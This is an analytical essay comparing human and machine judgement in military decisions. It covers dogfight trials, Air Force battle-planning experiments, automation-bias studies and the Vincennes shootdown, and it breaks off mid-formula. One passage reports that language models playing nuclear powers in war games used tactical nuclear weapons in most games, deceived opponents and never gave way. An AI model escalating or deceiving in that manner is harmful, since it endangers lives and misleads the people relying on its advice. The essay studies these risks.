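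Much of the human disadvantage comes from inconsistency. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He worked out how much weight each clinician had given to each score, and used those weights to build a statistical copy of the clinician. On new cases, the copies almost always beat the people they imitated. They had the same opinions about which scores mattered but applied them the same way every time. If *R* is the share of the variation in a person's judgements that is consistent, and the rest is random, then

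*r*(person) = √*R* × *r*(copy),

where *r* is the correlation with the truth and the copy captures everything consistent in the person's judgement. For example, if *R* is 0.64 and the copy's correlation is 0.50, the person's is only 0.40. An officer who would classify the same drone footage differently on Tuesday and Thursday has this problem, however much he knows. The remedy can also do harm, because a copy of an officer who is prejudiced against men in robes will never have a lucky lapse.

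None of these studies involved combat, and Grove and colleagues included only predictions about people. Some subjects did try to deceive, and detecting faked illness was one of the tasks in which formulas did much better than clinicians. But people who fake illness have rarely had a chance to study the formula and test ways of beating it, whereas an enemy army would do both.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

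Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to establish where they disagreed, and reported in 2009 that they mostly agreed. Both held that intuition is recognition, in which a cue calls up something stored in memory. It is trustworthy only if the environment contains stable cues to what will happen and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who notice that a newborn is developing an infection before the blood test turns positive meet both conditions. Stock-pickers lack stable cues, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. Firefighters in a skyscraper with unusual structural damage may have good cues available that they have never had the chance to learn.

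How sure a person feels is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because an intuition based on skill feels the same as one based on a misleading resemblance. In some environments, people also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. His predictions kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so infected them.

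The conditions apply to tasks rather than whole professions. A 1992 review by James Shanteau listed photo interpreters among the professionals who show real expertise and intelligence analysts among those who perform poorly, though both may study the same enemy division.

Kahneman and Klein think formulas have a clear advantage over people when outcomes are either very hard or very easy to predict. People miss weak cues or use them inconsistently. When the cues are very strong, nearly everyone gets the answer right, but the formula still does better because people's attention occasionally lapses. But a formula needs the right variables, a measurable outcome, many similar past cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Kahneman and Klein would keep people supervising it, partly to notice when conditions change.

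They group warfare with poker, as a field where outcomes are uncertain but good moves reliably improve the odds. Warfare is too broad a category to settle who should make a particular decision, because it includes tasks as different as tracking a missile and guessing what a dictator wants.

### Missiles, fighters and foreign leaders

Missile defence comes closest to meeting both conditions. A missile's speed, height and course follow physical laws and are hard to disguise in the last few seconds. Real attacks are rare, but an officer can practise on hundreds of simulated ones in a month and learn at once whether he was right, so he can develop real skill. But a machine can learn from the same cases, and it reacts faster and does not lose concentration after six quiet hours.

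A single unidentified aircraft near a coast in peacetime is a much harder case. It could be an attacker or an airliner with a broken transponder, the device that identifies it to radar, and some of the same cues fit both. Simulator practice may make the officer's judgement worse. If half the unidentified aircraft in the simulator attack and almost none at sea do, the officer learns to expect an attack. Software tuned on the same scenarios would develop the same bias.

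A soldier trying to tell fighters from civilians has less reliable cues and poorer feedback. A rifle may be strong evidence in one village but weak evidence in another where every shepherd owns one, and fighters choose their clothes and behaviour to defeat whatever cues soldiers are using. A soldier who lets a man walk past seldom finds out who he was. If he shoots, and his unit reports every dead man of military age as an enemy, he is told that his mistakes were successes. Like the physician, he then grows more confident with each error.

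Searching people at a checkpoint teaches soldiers much more, since they either find a weapon or don't. A platoon that has searched people on the same street for six months may have learned to judge people there well, and still be badly overconfident in the next town. Ramos's belief that soldiers infer intent from context is therefore plausible for some soldiers in some places, but we can't tell which from their years of service. Software will also learn the unit's mistakes if its makers label the training pictures from the unit's own reports.

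Judging what an enemy leader intends to do over the next few years meets neither condition. There are few similar cases, the leader hides his plans and may change them, and it takes years to find out what he does. Even then, the answer is often ambiguous, since a leader who didn't attack may have been deterred or may never have meant to. Kahneman and Klein treat long-term political forecasts as practically impossible. They cite Philip Tetlock's study, in which highly educated experts predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

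Short-term warnings are different, because an army has to move fuel, bridging equipment and field hospitals before it invades. American officials publicly warned of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine before it began in February 2022. Even then, the preparations were better evidence that Russia could invade than that its president had decided to.

Formulas can't make reliable long-term forecasts either, because the events involved have too little regularity. People who want humans to control strategy therefore can't argue that humans have better foresight. A better argument is that strategy requires what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgement, since somebody has to decide which losses are worth risking even when nobody can foresee them.

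### Dogfights

Several armed forces and researchers have tested people and machines on the same task. Simulated close combat between two aircraft is about as favourable to learning as any military task can be, because the physics is known, a fight lasts minutes, and the result is clear.

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Programs from eight teams fought one another, and the winner, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none. The program was trained by reinforcement learning, which means it tried actions and gradually changed its behaviour to get more rewards for good results. It had practised in far more simulated fights than any pilot could fly in a lifetime.

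The program was always given its opponent's exact position, whereas in combat it would have to find him with sensors he was trying to jam. The aircraft had guns but no missiles, neither side had a wingman, and the enemy's identity was never in doubt. To score, an aircraft had to hold its opponent in its line of fire within gun range. Heron's program often did so while flying straight at the pilot, which Air Force training rules restrict because the aircraft may collide. The program lost nothing by taking that risk, but in a real collision an air force would lose an expensive aircraft. The trial showed that the machine was better at precise manoeuvring and aiming under these rules, which is only part of a fighter pilot's job.

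DARPA and the Air Force then put newer programs into the X-62A, a modified F-16. Over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over. The Air Force did not publish who won. The public evidence therefore shows that a program can safely fly a dogfight in a real aircraft, which was far from certain in 2020, but it does not show that a program can outfight a good pilot in the air.

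In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, a program made by the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter in exercises beyond visual range, including one against another real Gripen. This is closer to how air forces expect modern fighters to fight, with radar and missiles. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled when to fire, but the pilot decided whether to fire, so even a clear win would have been a joint result of program and pilot.

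### Battle plans

The US Air Force has tested machines against military staffs in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first experiment, which brought officers and software developers together in Las Vegas in April 2025.

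In DASH 2, that August, people and software had to plan attacks on specified targets using only the aircraft and weapons allotted to them. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that a human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Per plan, the software was about 400 times as fast, but Claude also said that not all of its plans would work.

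The Department of War gave a more favourable account. It said the software was as accurate as the human staff after two weeks of development, and that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, it said, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted Claude's measured account with a press release in which a colonel said the experiment had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical".

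Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 for each problem. If 30 per cent were unworkable, as in the case the department mentions, a commander would have 90 bad plans among the 300. An officer who took one minute to check each plan would need five hours per problem, losing all the time the software had saved. Extra plans are useful only if something can sort them quickly. Software can check fuel and range, but it may miss a flaw its makers didn't think of, such as a camera that can't see through that day's cloud.

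In DASH 3 the machines did much better. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management* reports that seven software teams, six from industry and one from the Air Force, worked with American, Canadian and British officers. The problems included long-range strikes, electronic warfare and moving aircraft to new bases. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and the best of it reached 97 per cent. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said his team saw no hallucinations (plausible inventions by the software). Breaking Defense (2026) called this a stark contrast to other recent Air Force tests, in which experimental planning programs had made subtle errors.

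The gap between 48 and 97 per cent probably exaggerates the machines' advantage, because it compares the best software with typical human performance. If several staffs had planned by hand, the best would presumably have beaten 48 per cent. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* also reports that Air Force training does not typically cover the scenario. On Kahneman and Klein's account, officers who have never practised a problem shouldn't have reliable intuitions about it. The result is still useful, because wars involve many problems that nobody has practised, but it is weak evidence about how officers perform the work they trained for.

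The scoring measured whether a plan could be carried out and made tactical sense, but nobody flew the plans against an enemy who could respond. Computers should be better than people at checking whether a bomber has the fuel, escort and time to reach its target, because that is largely calculation, but judging whether the plan would surprise the enemy is a different kind of task. The software also received the list of available aircraft, whereas in a war the staff may not know which aircraft they still have. A system that plans from a wrong list will quickly produce invalid plans, though it can also replan quickly once someone corrects the list.

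The Air Force has continued the series with newer software. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in a related experiment. In a later DASH, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew, and researchers collected data on the crew's workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. Speed and workload matter to a tired staff, but neither measures how good the plans were. To measure that, the Air Force would need to give the best software and the best staffs the same problems, including some the staffs know well, and have judges score the plans without knowing who wrote them.

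### War games with language models

Planning fuel and escorts is very different from deciding whether to escalate a crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. The experts played in teams, advising the American president. The researchers gave OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation the same scenario and asked them either to choose for a team directly or to write out a discussion among its members before choosing.

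The people and the models broadly agreed on what to do but differed significantly on particular actions. The models could be more aggressive, and the difference depended on the model used and whether it wrote a discussion first. The simulated advisers also agreed with each other unusually often. Telling the model that every player was a pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the results, which is a serious defect in a tool for predicting how a real cabinet would argue.

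The study measured how closely the models resembled experts, which doesn't show how good their decisions were, because nobody knows the right answer to a hypothetical crisis. By Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, there is little reason to trust the experts' intuition here, since they have had no chance to learn from prompt feedback on repeated wars over Taiwan. A model that differed from them might have made better or worse decisions. The scenario was also easier than a real crisis for both the experts and the models, because a tidy written brief set out the situation. Real leaders get contradictory reports, some of which the enemy has planted.

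Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match the signal. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

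In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attack was rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever gave way to the other side. They also reasoned in some depth about what their opponents believed, and deceived them. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more readily when the game had a deadline, so a staff that tested it only without a deadline would have dangerously underestimated how readily it escalates.

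Payne's games allowed for some of the confusion of war by including accidents, in which an action turned out more severe than the player had intended. But the models still had a clear menu of moves and a reliable record of earlier events, and winning depended on territory, not on how many people survived. A model that treats the exercise as a game to be won may use nuclear weapons for the same reason that a chess player gives up a queen. No one knows whether it would do so if it believed the deaths were real, and it would be reckless to find out by experiment.

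Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but comparing that record with the 95 per cent in Payne's games is unfair to the models, because most real crises never came near the situations in those games. No human experts played the games, so the results can't show that people would have done better. They do show that a model can reason fluently about strategy and still not show restraint, which matters to any government that is thinking of taking a model's advice in a crisis.

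Payne's experiment only partly updates Lamparth's, because it used a different scenario and different rules as well as newer models. All three of his models now have successors, which may behave differently. A better test would put the current models and a new group of experts through the same crisis, with the same false reports and deadline. Researchers would agree beforehand on which outcomes count as failures. The test still couldn't identify the best decision, but it could show how often the experts and the models each started a nuclear war over a false report.

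## How well people check machine advice

Many armed forces hope to combine a machine's speed with a person's judgement by having software recommend an attack and an officer approve it. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, doubt the reasoning behind this compromise, which is that the two together should do better than either alone because each can do things the other can't. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the pair gets the benefit of both only if someone can tell, case by case, whose answer to use.

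### Watching a machine that usually works

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who think people are unreliable try to remove them but can't automate everything, so the operator is left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

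Bainbridge cites experiments going back to 1950 to show that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making the operator log the readings doesn't ensure attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

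Taking over is harder still, because skills fade without practice. An operator who once brought a process smoothly to a new setting may overshoot after a year of only watching. He will have to act when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than usual. He also needs to know what the plant has been doing, and Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An air-defence officer who has to take over in the middle of an attack has no time to do this.

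She also worried that the first people to supervise an automated plant were relying on skills they had learned by running it manually, which their successors would never acquire. Armies should worry about this too. A trial in which experienced targeting officers check new software may show how well the arrangement works now, but not how well it will work with officers who have never found a target without the software.

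Bainbridge argues that if engineers install a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, the person can't check in real time that it is deciding correctly. He can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This is persuasive when both are working from the same data. But a reviewer can still be useful if he has information that the computer lacks. An officer who knows that a clinic moved into a warehouse last week can stop a strike on it, even if the software is far better than he is at recognising warehouses.

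Her half-hour limit applies to people with too little to do, and an officer approving targets may have too much. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece on Ukraine, describes safeguards that exist only in name, because there are more targets than any operator can review. Hill and Gerras predict that overloaded officers will approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without scrutiny, or change the system's settings so that fewer decisions reach them. The human would still officially be in the loop. They offer no experiment to support the prediction, but an army could test it by comparing the settings before and after a busy exercise.

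Some operators trust the machine too little. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. Sometimes a person should not intervene. Perry World House gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy tells to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

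### Cadets, students and enemy aircraft

Bainbridge's paper argued from other people's research, and hardly any of the experiments since then have tested soldiers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

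Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they each did ten scored rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft and some features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, with a note saying that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or was still going through that process. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep their first answer or switch.

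The main analysis covers only the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer themselves.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when AI advice was correct | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

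The percentages are shares of all the rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, so they understate how often bad advice misled people. Kahn and colleagues also analysed 870 rounds in which the advice was wrong. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that the public followed wrong advice 18.2 per cent of the time and the cadets 8.3 per cent, still less than half as often.

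The 229 cadet cases in the last row, which Kahn and colleagues call "algorithm aversion", probably include many in which the cadet had identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree, and had nothing to change. If half of the AI's advice was correct, as random choice would give, the cadets received about 258 pieces of correct advice, and rejecting 229 would mean turning down nearly nine in ten. This casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that cadets were as reluctant as the public to accept good advice.

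A rough correction assumes that first answers in these rounds were as good as in practice. About 199 of the 258 cadet answers would then have been right already, leaving about 30 real rejections of good advice in 59 chances, or half. The same calculation for the public gives about 304 in 382, or four-fifths. The true rates could be quite different, because the scored rounds were harder than practice. But 45 per cent is not the rate at which soldiers refuse good advice, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

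The practice scores also make the public's errors look more reasonable. With two possible answers, a score of 52 per cent is barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser with extensive training, even if the adviser turns out to be wrong. Adjusting for practice scores accounts for some of this, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

It is therefore hard to say how much of the cadets' advantage came from military education. Kahn and colleagues think training is a plausible cause but say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, 45 per cent of those invited. Men and people who studied science or engineering made up a larger share of the cadets than of the public. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, when far more people had used chatbots and caught them making things up. More cadets disagreed than agreed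 that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. Kahn and colleagues argue that the dates don't matter much, because the aircraft task hadn't changed and most people still know little about AI. A 2025 survey of civilian students would be a better comparison.

The survey took the typical cadet 12 minutes at a screen. Nobody was tired, frightened or responsible for a death, and cadets earned a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course's points for finishing, however well they did. They also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer who sees the software's recommendation first may never form his own opinion.

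The experiment couldn't test how people respond when a system fails to flag something it should, because participants who received no advice couldn't change their answers. Half of the advice was also wrong, and an army would be unlikely to field software that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people over-rely more often on automation that is always highly accurate than on automation whose accuracy varies. Cadets who resist wrong advice when it is common may therefore miss it when it occurs only once in a hundred times.

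### Knowledge, time and the kind of question

The public sample came from a larger experiment on 9,000 adults, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024). Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They estimated that people with the least background in AI switched answers on its advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

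The curve has the predicted shape, but switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was as likely to be right as wrong. Judged by switching alone, the most knowledgeable people look more averse to AI than the novices. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly during practice. Those who knew little about AI made the right decision about the algorithm's advice about half the time, while those who knew a lot did so nearly 70 per cent of the time. But few people were at the top of the scale, and background explained very little of the variation in people's behaviour.

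Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answer on AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Armies could therefore reduce over-reliance on AI by teaching people to recognise aircraft, without teaching them about AI.

Other experiments have found much more deference. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation with uncertain images. Participants reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed, although it disagreed at random and so gave them no information about who was a fighter. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, and making it more humanlike increased trust only modestly.

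In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article in Stanford's student newspaper, Gupta (2026) reports a Wharton business school study in which people followed an AI assistant about three-quarters of the time when it was wrong. A 30-second time limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow its wrong advice, which is enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 75 per cent.

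People also seem to treat a machine's moral advice differently from its claims about what a picture shows. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants who had a robot adviser often questioned its moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody in that group reported following it blindly. These are self-reports, though, and someone swayed by advice may sincerely believe he would have made the same choice anyway. Still, a military reviewer might too readily accept a machine's identification of a fighter, then reject its sound estimate of how many civilians live next door because the estimate looks like a moral question.

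How often people follow bad advice depends on how easily they can see that it is bad. An army therefore can't use the 8 per cent from the West Point experiment, or the three-quarters from Wharton, as the error rate of its own reviewers.

### Whether the pair beats its better half

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which makes different kinds of score comparable:

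*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*,

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average scores of the two groups, *s* is the typical spread of scores within them, and *J* is a small correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). A company could truthfully report that its software helps officers make better decisions, even if the software would have done better without them.

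People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

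Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. The AI was wrong 27 per cent of the time in both tasks, so by the formula in the first section, a reviewer helps only if the share of its errors he corrects is more than 2.7 times the share of its right answers he wrongly overrides. People who knew birds met this threshold, but people guessing about hotel reviews didn't. This is a problem for the usual case for human approval, because armies most want machines for tasks that machines do better than people.

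These experiments mostly predate today's AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reviewed 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35), though the second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so some of the numbers may be wrong. The agreement with the earlier review is reassuring because the two reviews share almost no studies.

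"The better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because the researchers knew which one had done better in each experiment. A commander may not know whether his software or his staff will do better against an enemy who has changed tactics, and he may keep both as insurance. An average score also counts every error equally, so it can undervalue a reviewer who prevents wrongful attacks, as the sum in the first section can.

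The newer review also suggests dividing the task, because combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of it. In more than 95 per cent of the older systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. A headquarters could instead let software measure the distance from a target to the nearest houses and have an officer find out whether anyone is living in them. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the experiments which divided the work may have differed in other ways too, so the approach is promising but not established.

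### What a reviewer adds

An invented example shows how much the outcome depends on the reviewer. A force watches 1,000 people, of whom 50 are lawful targets. Its software flags 90 per cent of the lawful targets and 10 per cent of the other 950 people, which gives 45 correct flags and 95 false ones. An officer then reviews all 140 flags and approves 90 per cent of the correct ones. The table shows the average result for an officer who rejects few of the false flags and for one who rejects most.

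| | Correct approvals | False approvals | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Officer rejects 20% of false flags | 40.5 | 76 | 35% |
| Officer rejects 80% of false flags | 40.5 | 19 | 68% |

The first officer is almost useless, because he raises the share of correct approvals by only three percentage points and loses 4.5 lawful targets in doing so. An official could still truthfully say that a human approved every attack. The second officer removes four-fifths of the mistakes, but nearly a third of the people he approves are still not lawful targets.

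If an officer approves a share *a* of the correct flags and a share *b* of the false ones, then

odds after review = odds before review × *a* / *b*,

where the odds are correct flags divided by false ones. They start at 45 to 95, or 0.47. The first officer multiplies them by 1.125 and the second by 4.5. An officer who approves everything multiplies them by 1. For 95 per cent of approvals to be correct, *a*/*b* would have to be about 40, so an officer who still approved 90 per cent of the correct flags would have to catch almost 98 per cent of the false ones. None of the experiments above gives much reason to expect that of a person under pressure.

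Better software can reduce false flags as much as a better officer can. If the software wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the 950 people instead of 10 per cent, there would be 19 false flags before any review, and 70 per cent of all flags would be correct. The second officer would probably catch fewer than 80 per cent of those 19, because improvements to software tend to remove the obvious mistakes first.

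### Making the check stronger

Most obviously, reviewers need time. At 20 seconds each, which is what one Israeli officer reportedly spent on targets in Gaza, the 140 flags take 47 minutes. At ten minutes each, they take more than 23 hours. A commander who wants real scrutiny has to provide more reviewers or accept fewer attacks. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics gave this warning at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that armies can't keep their present standard of oversight at machine speed. It recommends that allied governments redesign oversight and agree now on which judgements should stay human.

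Bainbridge had a stricter rule for failures that develop within seconds. No operator can respond in time, so the automatic response must be reliable. If engineers can't make it reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Applied to weapons, this rule would mean that a human with a two-second veto can't make up for software that isn't good enough to run alone.

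More time helps little if the reviewer spends it on the same blurred image that the software used. He needs information that the software didn't have, which he could get by calling the unit nearest the target or checking another office's list of protected sites. He could also record his own identification before he sees the recommendation, as the cadets did, though this would slow him down. In the invented example, a second officer as good as the strong one would raise the share of correct approvals from 68 to 91 per cent, but only if he worked from different information, so that his mistakes were independent of the first officer's.

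A reviewer can also learn to make the machine's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images with the help of a biased AI kept making its characteristic errors when they later worked without it. A reviewer who learned the job from the software's recommendations is therefore a weaker check on them than his separate role suggests. Armies could keep some reviewers who learned to identify targets without the software.

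Training has to include doing the job by hand. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that was impossible, practice on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted operators to practise general ways of diagnosing faults. She also saw the irony in training people to follow procedures and then relying on their intelligence in situations the procedures don't cover. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point, arguing that engineers treat variation in how people work as a liability, although procedures and automation would rarely work without it. An officer who delays a strike because something looks odd is departing from the routine, and if an army punishes every such delay, its reviewers will soon approve everything.

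False recommendations meant to keep reviewers alert are better used in exercises than slipped into the daily stream of real ones, where one could get through to a gun crew. Bainbridge also thought that artificially increasing a computer's failures would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. Armies have an advantage over most employers here, as Perry World House points out, because they decide who may use a system, how those people train and what rules they follow.

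Reviewers also need to know where the system fails. The cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the adviser's note mentioned extensive testing. That was sensible, but it didn't help them because the note had no bearing on whether the advice was right. A specific warning, such as that the software confuses mortar tubes with irrigation pipes, is much more useful than a general assurance about testing. Explanations from the AI are less certain to help. Vaccaro and colleagues found that they had no significant effect in the older experiments, but in the newer ones people gained more from AI when it explained its advice.

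Suppose testers in the invented example find that 76 of the 95 false flags are farm workers carrying long tools at harvest time, and that only 5 of the 45 correct flags look similar. A rule to reject every flag of that kind leaves 40 correct flags and 19 false ones, so 68 per cent are correct before an officer looks at any of them. The rule does as well as the strong reviewer and takes no time, and he can then concentrate on the remaining 59 flags. But it also rejects five real targets, and fighters who learn of it will start carrying long farm tools.

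Testers won't find all such failures beforehand because, as Schraagen warns in *Bounded Autonomy*, developers can make almost anything work under ideal enough conditions. Reviewers will learn about the rest only if someone investigates after an attack to find out who was hit.

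## What accident investigations say about human and machine error

Unlike experiments, investigations of mistaken attacks can sometimes examine how a frightened crew acted when there was a real enemy, using a second-by-second recording of what the equipment showed. Investigators also know the outcome, which affects whom they blame. In most well-documented cases, the force that made the mistake also ran the investigation.

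### The *Vincennes* and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus bound for Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapon-control system.

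| | The ship's data | What members of the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A code open to civilian aircraft, throughout the flight | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters had used |
| Height | Climbing, past 12,000 feet at the decision to fire | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, just over 3 miles from its centre | Off the usual path and turning to attack |

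To read a transponder's code, the ship had to send it a radio query. One operator aimed the query at the aircraft as it took off and left the setting there for almost 90 seconds. Operators had to move the setting by hand to follow an aircraft, so the equipment kept querying the area around the airfield after this one had flown on. Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. The operator announced a possible F-14, and most of the team accepted it. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show that he had heard.

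In the last half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his screen should have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed this on without checking the screen in front of him. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", which Arkin hopes robots will avoid. On this view, the petty officer was sure that an attack was coming and unconsciously changed the data to fit. Fogarty also considered that the petty officer may have called out the aircraft's distance, which was falling, and that his listeners mistook the numbers for altitude. If so, stricter rules for speaking on the ship's internal circuits might have helped more than keeping the crew calm.

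Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, so the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the gunboats, and books and loose equipment were falling off the desks. On the nearby frigate *Sides*, where things were quieter, the captain judged the aircraft no threat. Two of his crew later said they had taken it for a civilian flight and told an officer, but that officer did not remember hearing it.

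Aegis supplied a code, a height and a speed, and people had to work out the rest. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The official record therefore contradicts Kahn and colleagues, who write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and that the crew rejected its answer. The crew had no recommendation to reject, so the case is poor evidence of algorithm aversion. It is better evidence for the weak-link view, because Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's data, he "might not have engaged".

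The data were also hard to use. Rogers and his advisers had to look for altitude on a small readout because the large screens they watched did not show it. Crowe recommended that the Navy consider displaying "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

Many of the signs that worried Rogers were almost worthless. The aircraft had taken off from a military airfield, was heading for the ship, and did not answer warnings. But a flight to Dubai would also have left from that airfield and flown towards the ship, and Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with the climb to monitor the distress frequency. If the signs are independent, the odds formula from the previous section extends to all of them:

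odds of an attack after the signs = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × …,

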